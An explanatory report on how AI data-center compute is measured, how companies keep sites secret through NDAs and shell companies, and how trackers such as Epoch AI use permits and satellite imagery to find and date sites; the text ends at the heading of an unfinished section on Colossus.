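# Secrecy in data-center siting and what outsiders can know about where frontier AI compute is built

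## What is frontier AI compute, and how is it measured?

Frontier AI compute is the specialised chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models, and the data centers that house those chips. Training produces a model from large amounts of data, and running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The largest data centers now need as much electricity as a big city.

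Companies building AI data centers often practise siting secrecy, which means withholding a site's owner, user, size or purpose while they obtain land, permits and power. Organisations outside the industry, called trackers, try to fill the gaps by compiling data from open sources. One tracker, the research group Epoch AI, publishes a database of large AI data centers. Most public figures on the size of these sites are Epoch AI's estimates, not disclosures by the companies.

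### What stands on the site

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work. Nvidia's GPUs are the most familiar kind, but Google, Amazon and Huawei also design their own, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively. Each server holds several chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking gear, and servers are stacked in racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. It is a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor and, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. Racks in data centers that do other work commonly use about 10 kilowatts. The most power-dense AI racks are still ahead of the wider industry. In March 2026, Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* described racks above 50 kilowatts as "increasingly common".

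Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans cannot carry it away fast enough. Instead, liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. The site then usually releases the heat outdoors through air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerator coils, or cooling towers, which let some of the water evaporate. Both are bulky and sit around the building or on its roof.

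A substation and rows of backup generators also usually stand outside. The substation connects the site to the grid, and the generators, mostly diesel, take over if the main supply fails. Some sites also have their own gas turbines, because a turbine can be running before the full grid connection is ready.

A "data center" can be more than one building. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as a single AI data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a chip owner or facility operator, and run AI hardware. It does not require the buildings to be networked together. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is spread over more than one site. A stricter definition would reduce the size of some entries in any list of the largest data centers.

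### Why megawatts, and which megawatts

Electrical power is a more useful measure of an AI data center than floor area or chip count. Floor area is a poor measure because one rack can use ten times the power of another. Chip counts would be better, but companies seldom publish them, and chips differ greatly. Both problems are smaller with power. Power also limits how many chips a site can run and strongly influences where companies build, and outsiders can find evidence of it in permits and equipment. Companies use this measure themselves. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has given its total computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

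A figure in megawatts can refer to at least four different things. One example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which is owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described the site's first cluster as about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors with about 210 megawatts of "compute power", which is not a standard term. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets the term as the power of the servers, and puts the IT power of the same cluster at 239 MW.

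Epoch AI has published typical ratios between these layers of power, based mainly on Nvidia's reference designs. These ratios give the following values for the first cluster at Colossus 2.

| What the figure includes | Ratio to the row above | First cluster at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | | 137 MW |
| Servers: adds ordinary processors, memory and links inside each server | 1.53 | 210 MW |
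| IT power: adds switches between servers and management machines | 1.14 | 239 MW |
| Facility power: adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.4 | 335 MW |

Only the 210 figure comes from the company. The others are calculated, and the real site's figures will differ somewhat because cooling systems vary in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone, here 239 MW. Facility power is all the power the site needs at full load, here 335 MW. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity, here 335 ÷ 239, or 1.4.

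Peak PUE differs from the industry's ordinary PUE, which compares energy consumed over a period such as a year. Cooling uses the most power on hot summer days, so the peak ratio tends to be a little higher than the average. Google's yearly average was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence of another value. At 1.2, the Memphis cluster would need 287 MW instead of 335 MW.

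Even OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatt figure is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant facility power, which would leave less than 1.9 gigawatts for the computing equipment.

Large AI data centers also draw less power than their capacity, on average 60–80% of it according to Epoch AI, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. Some capacity figures are for planned sites rather than operating ones. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at 2,263 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI does not expect Microsoft to finish it until 2028.

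### From power to computing

Newer chips do more computing per megawatt than older ones, so trackers compare sites' computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given peak performance. The H100 is a convenient reference because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

A chip's rating in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its rated peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Eight-bit numbers are a coarse format, but they are precise enough for much AI work. A GB200 processor rates 2.53 H100e, so the 110,000 in the first cluster at Colossus 2 amount to about 278,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them would be 2.3 million H100e.

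With servers and networking included, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power and a GB200 about 2,090. That works out at roughly 690 H100e per megawatt for the older chip and 1,210 for the newer. Someone who knows a building's power but not its chips could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of nearly two, before any error in the power figure itself. (Trackers often have to infer both, the power from visible cooling equipment and the chips from the owner's likely purchases.)

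H100e is based on chip specifications. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification. H100e also doesn't measure how heavily the chips are used.

### Who stands behind a building

Up to five parties could be called "the company behind" a data center: the landowner, the developer that puts up the buildings, the operator that runs them, the chip owner, and the user whose AI models run there. One firm sometimes fills all five roles, but they are often split among different firms.

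At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the first of several built to serve OpenAI, the landowner, the builder, the chip owner and the AI developer are different companies. The campus belongs to Lancium, a former cryptocurrency-mining company. The financial news site BeBeez reported that Lancium leased the site to Crusoe. Crusoe, which also has a past in cryptocurrency, put up the buildings. The cloud company Oracle owns the chips, and Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-center projects, lists Oracle as leaseholder and as operator of the cloud infrastructure (not necessarily of the power and cooling plant). The models running on the chips are OpenAI's. A search for the landowner would presumably lead to Lancium, which is two or three contracts removed from OpenAI, the company most outsiders are curious about.

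Another developer, Vantage, is building a second Texas site about 20 km away for the same chip owner and user. Vantage calls the project "Frontier", while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) lists it under Stargate. Someone who didn't know that both names refer to the same site could easily mistake it for two projects.

Frontier AI developers commonly rent computing capacity. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use. Developers can even rent from competitors. SpaceXAI trains its own models, but in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use the entire capacity of SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor all use Colossus 2. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analysed a large dataset of such systems, cautioned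 that customers can reach many of them remotely through cloud services, so a system's location is not enough to determine who uses it.

### How large the largest sites are

As of the end of November 2026, the largest known operating site was Colossus 2, with an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites, and the users it lists for each, are below.

| Site | Chip owner | User | IT power | H100e |
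|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more power than the one in Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth less computing capacity. This is because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, while Abilene uses Nvidia's newer and more efficient Blackwell generation.

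These rankings go out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, a figure it had published in August. Three weeks later, the order had reversed.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has risen almost fifteenfold in a little over two years, from about 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that this record doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have improved. In June 2026, *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), described a 100 MW AI data center as large "but no longer frontier-training scale".

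Worldwide growth is somewhat slower than growth at the record-holding sites. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. These figures measure new capacity, so total capacity keeps growing even if quarterly sales level off.

That total was about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, counting all AI chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that running them all at once would take around 30 gigawatts of facility power, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database at the end of November 2026 hold only part of the world's AI chips. They had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power.

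Most AI chips do work other than frontier AI, such as running recommender systems or generating images, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Knowing that a large building is full of AI chips is therefore not enough to tell whether it houses frontier compute.

### Six facts about a site

An outsider who wanted to understand a particular data center would need six facts.

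1. Location: an address or coordinates, not just a county, and for a scattered campus like Prometheus the position of each part.
2. Owner: above all the chip owner, with the landowner, developer and operator as separate names where they differ.
3. User: the company or companies whose models run there, and how much of the site each one has.
4. Capacity: IT power and H100e, both in operation now and planned.
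5. Start date: the day the first chips began work, and the dates of later stages. At Abilene, land clearing began in June 2024 and the first Nvidia chips arrived a year later. By December 2025 about 100,000 GB200 chips were running, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, and construction continued into 2026.
6. Purpose: whether the building is for AI at all, and if so, whether for training, inference or something outside the frontier. The answer may be a mixture, since a site can run many jobs side by side, and it can change without any new construction.

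## What does siting secrecy hide, from whom and for how long?

In the documented American cases, companies kept their names from the public for months, and sometimes for about two years, while a few local officials knew who they were. The amount of power a company wants can become public long before its name does, and the type of chip at the site may never become public.

### How companies conceal a project

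The most common tool is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which a landowner or official promises not to share what the company tells them. In an NBC News investigation, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, Kainz (2025) found that these agreements can last for years after the first proposal. Many also require officials to warn the company before releasing a record.

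Companies also buy land and file applications through shell companies, whose owners can be hard to trace. According to Quartz, people can form one in Delaware or Nevada without disclosing who owns it. The federal government partly addressed this by requiring US companies to report their ultimate owners, but it dropped that requirement in March 2025. Code names such as "Project Blue" also hide which company is behind a project, and utilities can leave a customer's name out of the plans they file with regulators.

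One motive for secrecy is to keep down the price of land. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* reports that Neila Wilson, who manages data center engineering at the payments company Visa, told an industry event that the price "goes up exponentially" once a seller knows who is buying. Companies also want to keep designs and strategy from competitors, and some cite security. A buyer has less reason to hide its name once it owns the land, but competitors stay interested in what is inside the building.

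### Mason County, Kentucky

In March 2025, three men offered a doctor in Mason County $10 million for his 250-acre farm. They said they represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name it. He refused to sign their NDA, which offered limited information about the project's purpose, timeline and size. Kainz reports that 18 of the 20 residents who received offers agreed to sell if the project went ahead.

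Two months later, in May, East Kentucky Power Cooperative, the regional utility, reported that an unnamed customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts by 2028, according to WEKU (2025). (Kainz found July records from the same utility that give the date as 2031.) In August, local officials said publicly that the project was a data center. The county's economic development director added that the company was "the end user, not a speculative developer", The Ledger Independent reported. Residents therefore knew the rough location, the general purpose, a possible capacity and that the owner and user were the same company, but they did not know which company it was. Officials denied records requests from a resident and NBC News, citing a Kentucky exemption for businesses that have not yet disclosed their interest in a location.

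The zoning application added detail about the project. The trade database Baxtel's *Mason County Data Center* lists a 2,080-acre site with six buildings of 718,740 square feet each, three substations and a planned start in 2028. At a hearing in March 2026, a lawyer for residents demanded the builder's name. The developer's lawyer refused, explaining that people would probably not learn it until the county had approved the rezoning and the company had signed contracts for the 28 properties (WCPO, 2026). *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* (Snyder, 2026) reported that the county gave its final approval in May with the company still unnamed.

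On 13 October 2026 the head of the county government announced that the company was Meta, according to *Meta announced as partner in 2,000-acre controversial Maysville data center* (Schramm, 2026). That was 19 months after the offer to the doctor and 17 months after the power request became public. The project had been in the works for almost two years, according to *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (Swartsell, 2026).

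Other details became public along with Meta's name. Bailey (2026), in *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks*, analysed the tax agreement, which covers up to six data centers, and put the first phase at $10 billion. Under the agreement, Mason County formally buys the buildings and equipment and leases them back to Meta, an arrangement that exempts the property from property tax. Anyone who later looks up the owner in property records may well find the county listed instead of Meta.

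Capacity, however, became less clear. Kentucky Lantern's *See where data center developers are looking to build in Kentucky*, updated nine days after the announcement, still gives 1.2 GW. Baxtel gives 400 MW. EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026) gives 396 MW for the first phase, which could be consistent with 2.2 GW for the finished campus. The 1.2 GW figure is harder to reconcile with the others, and it is unclear whether any of these figures refers to IT power or facility power. If they all refer to facility power, and Meta used chips like the GB200 at a peak PUE of 1.2, the range from 396 MW to 2.2 GW would correspond to about 400,000 to 2.2 million H100e. Chips installed in 2028 will presumably provide more computing power per megawatt.

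State officials may yet narrow the range. According to East Kentucky Power Cooperative's *EKPC Post Hearing Comments* (2026), the state's utility regulator must review a data center's special contract to buy power from the cooperative, including the plan for supplying that power. A separate state authority would have to approve Meta's sales-tax exemption on equipment.

### What becomes public at each stage

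The Mason County project has not yet reached construction, so the later rows of the table below draw on other sites. The whole table is a generalisation from documented cases, not a survey.

| Stage | Usually public | Usually withheld | Who knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Little; sometimes a power request from an unnamed customer | Owner, user, purpose, start date, exact boundaries | A few local officials, the utility |
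| Zoning | Location, building plan, usually the purpose; often a rough capacity and start date | Owner in some cases, user | Local officials, some state officials |
| Permits, power and tax agreements | Often the owner; size of the investment | User if it is not the owner, chips | Local officials, the utility, state agencies |
| Construction | Owner, announced capacity, planned opening | Later expansions, chips, sometimes the user | The utility, the developer |
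| Operation | Location, usually the owner | Exact IT power, H100e, the shares of different users and purposes | The chip owner, operator and user; the utility for electricity drawn |

Reporters described only local and state approvals in Mason County. Federal agencies learn about data centers in other ways, including through confidential reports.

Some local officials may know about a project while others don't. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, were under an NDA about Amazon's Project Blue, so leaders in neighbouring Tucson, whose utilities would have supplied the water and power, learned about it only late in the process, Kainz reports. A wider group signed NDAs for Louisiana's "Project Lightning", including at least five state senators, the local tax assessor and every member of the development board that negotiated the deal, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials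 are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

A project's purpose can also stay hidden for longer than the table suggests. Kathryn Hoffman, who runs an environmental group in Minnesota, told Kainz that planning in Farmington had been under way for six months before residents knew the project was a data center. She also said that Minnesota cities often avoid the words "data center" in environmental reviews, so keyword searches of public records can miss these projects.

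### Does the builder's name come out first?

Capacity, chip type and user can stay hidden even after a data center opens. The builder's name usually emerges once someone files for permits, although the filing itself often doesn't contain it. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, a shell company called Goat Systems applied to build a data center. Officials who had signed NDAs then anonymously told a local newspaper that Meta was behind it, Data Center Dynamics reported. In Mount Orab, Ohio, Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* used corporate filings to connect a shell company called DB Stu to Meta. DB Stu had the same incorporation date as a confirmed Meta subsidiary, and its papers listed a middleman company that appears in the filings of several other Meta data center businesses. In Tulsa, the governor announced that Meta was behind "Project Anthem",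 according to OK Energy Today's *Meta starts data center in Tulsa* (2026).

Siting secrecy can hide which technology company is behind a data center. Quartz reported that a shell company called Willowbend Capital submitted permit applications for Google in Arkansas, and that Google's name did not appear in the public filings. In Georgia, a company called Morning Hornet took over a $42 billion project whose bond documents closely resembled those of another large data center deal. The official in charge of recruiting businesses would neither confirm nor deny to The Covington News that Morning Hornet was acting for Meta. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the backers of "Project Cumulus" withdrew without the large technology company behind it ever identifying itself.

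The claim about capacity is weaker. In Mason County, a capacity figure was public well before the name. In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta's involvement was already the "worst kept secret in Indiana", according to Kelly's *Details on long-expected Meta data center campus unveiled* (2026). At the groundbreaking, Meta gave a capacity of one gigawatt and an opening date of late 2027 or early 2028, but left the site's purpose open. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026) reported that the site could support both AI projects and Meta's social media business, so even someone who knows the owner, capacity and opening date can't say how much of the site will be AI compute.

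Announced capacities also change. Meta presented its Hyperion site in Louisiana in December 2024 as a $10 billion project on 2,250 acres, and an earlier projection put its capacity at more than 2 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Meta had quietly bought another 1,400 acres, and that ten gas power plants with 7.5 gigawatts of capacity were planned to supply the site. In July, Meta said the site would grow to 5 gigawatts (Fortune, 2026). For several months, the land purchases and power plans were a better guide to the site's eventual size than Meta's own figure.

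Sometimes a company fights to withhold a detail after its name is public. In Botetourt County, Virginia, people knew that Google was planning a data center complex, but the local water authority released records of how much water the complex could use only after months of legal dispute, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government. Where a site cools its machines by evaporation, its water use roughly indicates how much heat they give off, and so how much power they draw.

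Outsiders can also learn early which company will use a site. In Hancock County, Kentucky, the developer TeraWulf has a 20-year contract with Anthropic for a campus that will take over a former aluminium smelter's 482 MW power connection. WEKU (2026) reported the Anthropic deal and the size of the connection while the state was still considering the power contract. TeraWulf was probably open about the deal partly because a long lease to a well-known AI company is good news for its outside investors.

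Many other developers can't be so open. Bisnow reports that many have signed NDAs with big technology tenants that forbid them to name the user even after they have announced a project. Some developers have no tenant to name when they apply for permits, as the AI Now Institute's *Transparency* points out.

Direct evidence on whether chip type stays hidden is thin, because local disputes are mostly about land, water, power and the builder's identity. The best indirect evidence is that trackers often have to infer chip type, even for operating sites. SpaceX's disclosure about Colossus 2 is an exception, but it came from a document for prospective shareholders, not from a zoning file. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, told an industry event that the public approval process exposes all of the information about a proposed data center, "NDA or not". That may be roughly right for acreage,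 buildings and sometimes power, but the rezoning in Mason County went through without even the owner's name being disclosed.

### How common the agreements are

The most widely cited count of nondisclosure agreements comes from Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a student, Viktor Newby, sent freedom-of-information requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing project. They found that 25 of 31 localities had at least one such agreement with a data center company (University of Mary Washington, *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*). The Virginia Coalition for Open Government (2026) gives 31 of 35 for what appears to be the same study, but other accounts agree on 25 of 31.

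The study counts localities. A county with ten projects and one NDA counts the same as a county with ten NDAs, so Kainz mistakenly restated the result as 80% of data center "deals". The result could also be too high or too low. Uphaus, in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, described an early stage of the research, when some agreements with Amazon might have concerned warehouses and one county had barely responded. Bonds thinks the result is probably too low, because the definitions in some agreements may keep the agreements out of the public record. The study also leaves out NDAs with landowners. The agreements often covered a project's size and its energy and water demand, and sometimes the company's name, as in Culpeper County, whose contract was with an entity identified only as "The Company".

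In an NBC News article, Kainz writes that local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies in a majority of more than 30 data-center proposals across 14 states. "A majority" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and the article does not explain how NBC News chose the proposals. Contested projects attract reporters, so the sample may overrepresent secretive ones.

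Counting NDAs also misses secrecy that doesn't depend on them. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of seven major Wisconsin projects, and secrecy in the other three. All these counts cover the US, but Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) describes NDAs as common practice "in the US and elsewhere". None of the counts separates AI sites from other data centers or weights projects by size, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of frontier AI compute is covered by NDAs.

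### What Microsoft's change of policy leaves undisclosed

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments and would end its existing ones worldwide. It had one in Kenosha, Wisconsin, where a data center was under discussion, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). The new policy should make the owner, location and purpose of Microsoft's projects public sooner. In a case like Mason County, that could be a year or more sooner.

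The policy reveals much less about the other facts. GeekWire reported that Microsoft will still use NDAs when it buys land from private owners and will keep protecting its design information. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* says building permits may require detailed specifications of a data center's design, which the company will still try to keep out of public records where the law allows. Microsoft does not promise in the policy to publish chip types, H100e or the names of the companies whose models run on a site. It also warns that it may not have all of a project's details at the outset, because it buys the land before it designs the buildings.

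Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise at a legislative hearing in Ohio, according to Bisnow. Some governments have acted themselves. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor barred state agencies under his authority from signing NDAs with data center developers, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. The ban does not cover townships and counties. Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight such agreements in the state, and township and county officials were among the signatories.

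## How do outsiders find an AI data center and date its construction?

A data center is visible in satellite images even when NDAs keep officials from discussing it. Trackers usually start with a written lead, such as a news report that names a county. They then look for the site in satellite images, and use later images, permits and company statements to work out when each stage of construction happened. This method works well for large sites under construction. It works much less well for sites that nobody has written about, and it reveals little about what goes on inside a data center.

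### The main trackers

Epoch AI's free database held 13 sites, all in the United States, when Epoch AI announced it in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* on 4 November 2025. It held 86 by mid-September 2026 and 99 by the end of November. For each site, Epoch AI publishes annotated satellite images and estimates of power, computing capacity and cost over time. It prioritizes the largest sites, with a lower threshold outside the US, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It adds planned sites only once construction has started.

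SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, sells a much larger dataset called the *Datacenter Industry Model*. It includes more than 6,000 facilities and 200 companies, with data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. The firm works from property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. Its customers are cloud companies, chip and equipment suppliers, and investors, who receive an Excel workbook with quarterly updates. The price is available only from the sales team. SemiAnalysis advertises that the dataset splits OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and inference for individual buildings. This would fill one of the biggest gaps in the public data, but non-subscribers can't check it.

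The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) offers a free atlas of the country's data centers. PNNL's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026) describes a street-level map with layers for electricity, water and internet fibre, all of which anyone can download. The locations come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, so a site is missing if no volunteer has added it. The dataset behind the map, PNNL's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*, has fields for a site's name, operator and floor area but none for its power or chips. PNNL also projects where new hyperscale data centers are likely to appear, but it bases these projections on what such sites usually need, not on evidence of actual projects.

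Cleanview falls between the free databases and the expensive ones. In October 2026 its *Free Data Center Tracker Tool* counted 3,739 data centers in the US, of which 1,333 were operating and 2,359 planned. Cleanview charges $9,000 a year, or $4,900 for a one-time download, for a list of every building with its capacity, status, developer and tenant, according to its *Simple, transparent pricing*.

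These counts aren't comparable because Epoch AI's 99 sites are large campuses full of AI chips, while PNNL and Cleanview count data centers of every kind. Cleanview also often lists each building on a campus separately.

### From a county name to an address

Most of Epoch AI's discoveries begin with leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. Sometimes it finds a site by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus, its researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

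Epoch AI uses Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, as an example of how a search works. The first lead came from the New York Times, which reported in a feature excerpted by OODA Loop that Project Rainier, the group of data centers Amazon is building for Anthropic, would include facilities in Mississippi. The county was also publicly known, since Amazon had announced a $10 billion investment there in 2024, but the researchers didn't have the exact location.

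They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth, which is free, and noticed a big patch of newly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

Much of this depended on Amazon reusing a design. Each site a tracker identifies makes the company's next one easier to recognise, but a company that tries a new design or rents a building from a developer would be harder to spot this way. If a search of the images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents, and often finds a more precise address in a permit.

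A matching design also does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic as the user but marks this as speculative.

### What gives a data center away from above

From the air, a large AI data center looks a lot like a warehouse because both are big buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by the equipment outside, and looks for three signs in combination.

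The most useful sign of a data center is cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators are also rectangular and stand in neat rows along the walls, but they have no fans. The substation is usually a grey slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study based on two sites, adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

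None of the signs is fully reliable. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside separate buildings, and a substation next to a data center may serve another customer. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. At Madison, Epoch AI could see that Amazon was installing cooling equipment but lists the type of cooling as unknown, so the match with Indiana was probably better evidence than the fans.

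### What each kind of image shows

| Images | Detail | What they are good for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme | 10 m per pixel | Land clearing, new buildings, roofs | Free |
| Google Earth | Varies, much sharper than Sentinel-2 | Foundations, steel frames, some equipment | Free, but users can't choose the dates |
| Commercial satellites, such as those of Airbus and Vantor | 30–50 cm per pixel | Generators, turbines, substations, cooling units | From about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre |
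| Thermal satellites | Up to 3.5 m per pixel | Heat from equipment that is running | Commercial |
| Aircraft and drones | Depends on the camera and height | Individual turbines and, with a thermal camera, which of them are hot | The price of a flight |

One Sentinel-2 pixel covers as much ground as about 1,100 pixels of a 30 cm image. Sentinel-2 images can show a field turning into a building site, but they are too coarse for counting generators. Most equipment is recognisable at a resolution of 50 cm. Trackers need about 30 cm or better to count the small fans on air-cooled chillers, which helps them estimate a site's power.

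According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 per image, monthly images of each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $1.2 million a year. Trackers therefore rely on the free images and buy high-resolution ones sparingly. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had three high-resolution images of the Madison site.

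Satellites pass over a site often enough that a buyer could nearly always get a recent picture, unless clouds block the view. Old images are easier to obtain than new ones, which helps in reconstructing a site's history but is less useful for finding out what happened last week.

### Dating the stages

Because the free images go back years, a tracker who finds a site late can still date the start of work there. Site Selection reported that, for Madison, Amazon first called the local utility in spring 2023 and state approval followed in January 2024. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 2 October 2023, about three months before that approval.

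Construction then follows a fairly regular order, from bare ground to foundations, a steel frame, a roof and outer walls, and finally the cooling and electrical equipment. The roofs of Madison's first five buildings were finished around January 2025. On 11 March, crews were still installing generators and chillers. Epoch AI estimates that the five buildings were operational on 23 June, reasoning that the roofs had been complete for five months and the generators had been in place since April. A sharp image from 4 October confirmed that all five had their cooling and backup power.

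The confirmation came more than three months after the date it was meant to confirm, and it covered only the equipment outside. Nobody outside the companies saw the chips start running. For the next two buildings at Madison, Epoch AI allows nine months between a finished roof and operation, based on how long Amazon took in Indiana. Five months and nine months are both plausible, so a start date based mainly on the roof could be wrong by a few months.

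Company statements can help narrow down the date, though the date then depends partly on what the owner says. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI noted that the gas turbines looked connected and that there was little construction around them. It combined this with earlier posts by Elon Musk to conclude that 110,000 GB200 chips were running, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

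Permits are more useful for learning what a company plans to build than for tracking current construction. An application may give the number of buildings planned long before there is anything to photograph. But companies change their plans, and some local governments don't put permits online.

A tracker's figures can also jump because an earlier estimate was revised. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a public log of changes, separates these revisions from construction progress. On 28 October 2026 a revision raised the figure for Stargate Abilene from 421 to 618 MW, and four days later new construction raised it to 824 MW. Someone who looked only at the totals would think the site's capacity had nearly doubled in less than a week.

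### Can heat show when a site starts up?

Thermal images could show whether a data center that looks finished in ordinary images is running, because chillers, substations and turbines give off heat when they work.

SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, claims that its images can reveal that a data center has started operating days or weeks before this is publicly announced. This is a sales pitch with thin evidence. The example in SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and SatVu gives no case in which its date for the opening of an AI data center was later confirmed. The company published the claim in January 2026, before its HotSat-2 satellite launched on 30 March. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution would probably show useful detail, but treats the idea as a subject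 for future research.

Thermal cameras on drones have a better record so far, at least for power equipment. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to determine whether a site is operating. In PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See*, reporters flew a thermal drone near Stargate Abilene and found that one of its ten gas turbines was running that day. Heat is good evidence that a particular machine is on, but it doesn't show how much computing the site is doing. Most of Abilene's chips could have been running that day, because the site also has substations and a turbine may be there as a backup.

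### Ajman: a company ahead of its own building

The Federation's first case is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced it in October 2024 as a 100 MW site for AI, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The study compared the company's announcements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

Khazna's first claim, on 15 October 2024, was that it had broken ground. An image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it. Two fenced construction yards were already visible on 3 May, before Khazna had confirmed the location.

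Images contradict the next claim. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that even the foundations were unfinished. Later images show that the builders did not catch up in the 18 days between. On 28 May and 10 June, they were still laying what look like concrete slabs over the foundation layer. The steel was nearing completion only around August, and part of the eastern end was still bare on 22 August. According to the study, however, Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

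The opening date slipped as well. In October 2024 Khazna expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. That was optimistic, since data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 the company's date for the first phase was December 2026. Anyone who used the original date in a forecast would have counted the site more than a year too early.

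This case shows that a careful reader can catch an error of several months without paying for images. But it covers only one site and one company, so it can't show how often announcements run ahead of construction.

### Colossus: 35 turbines

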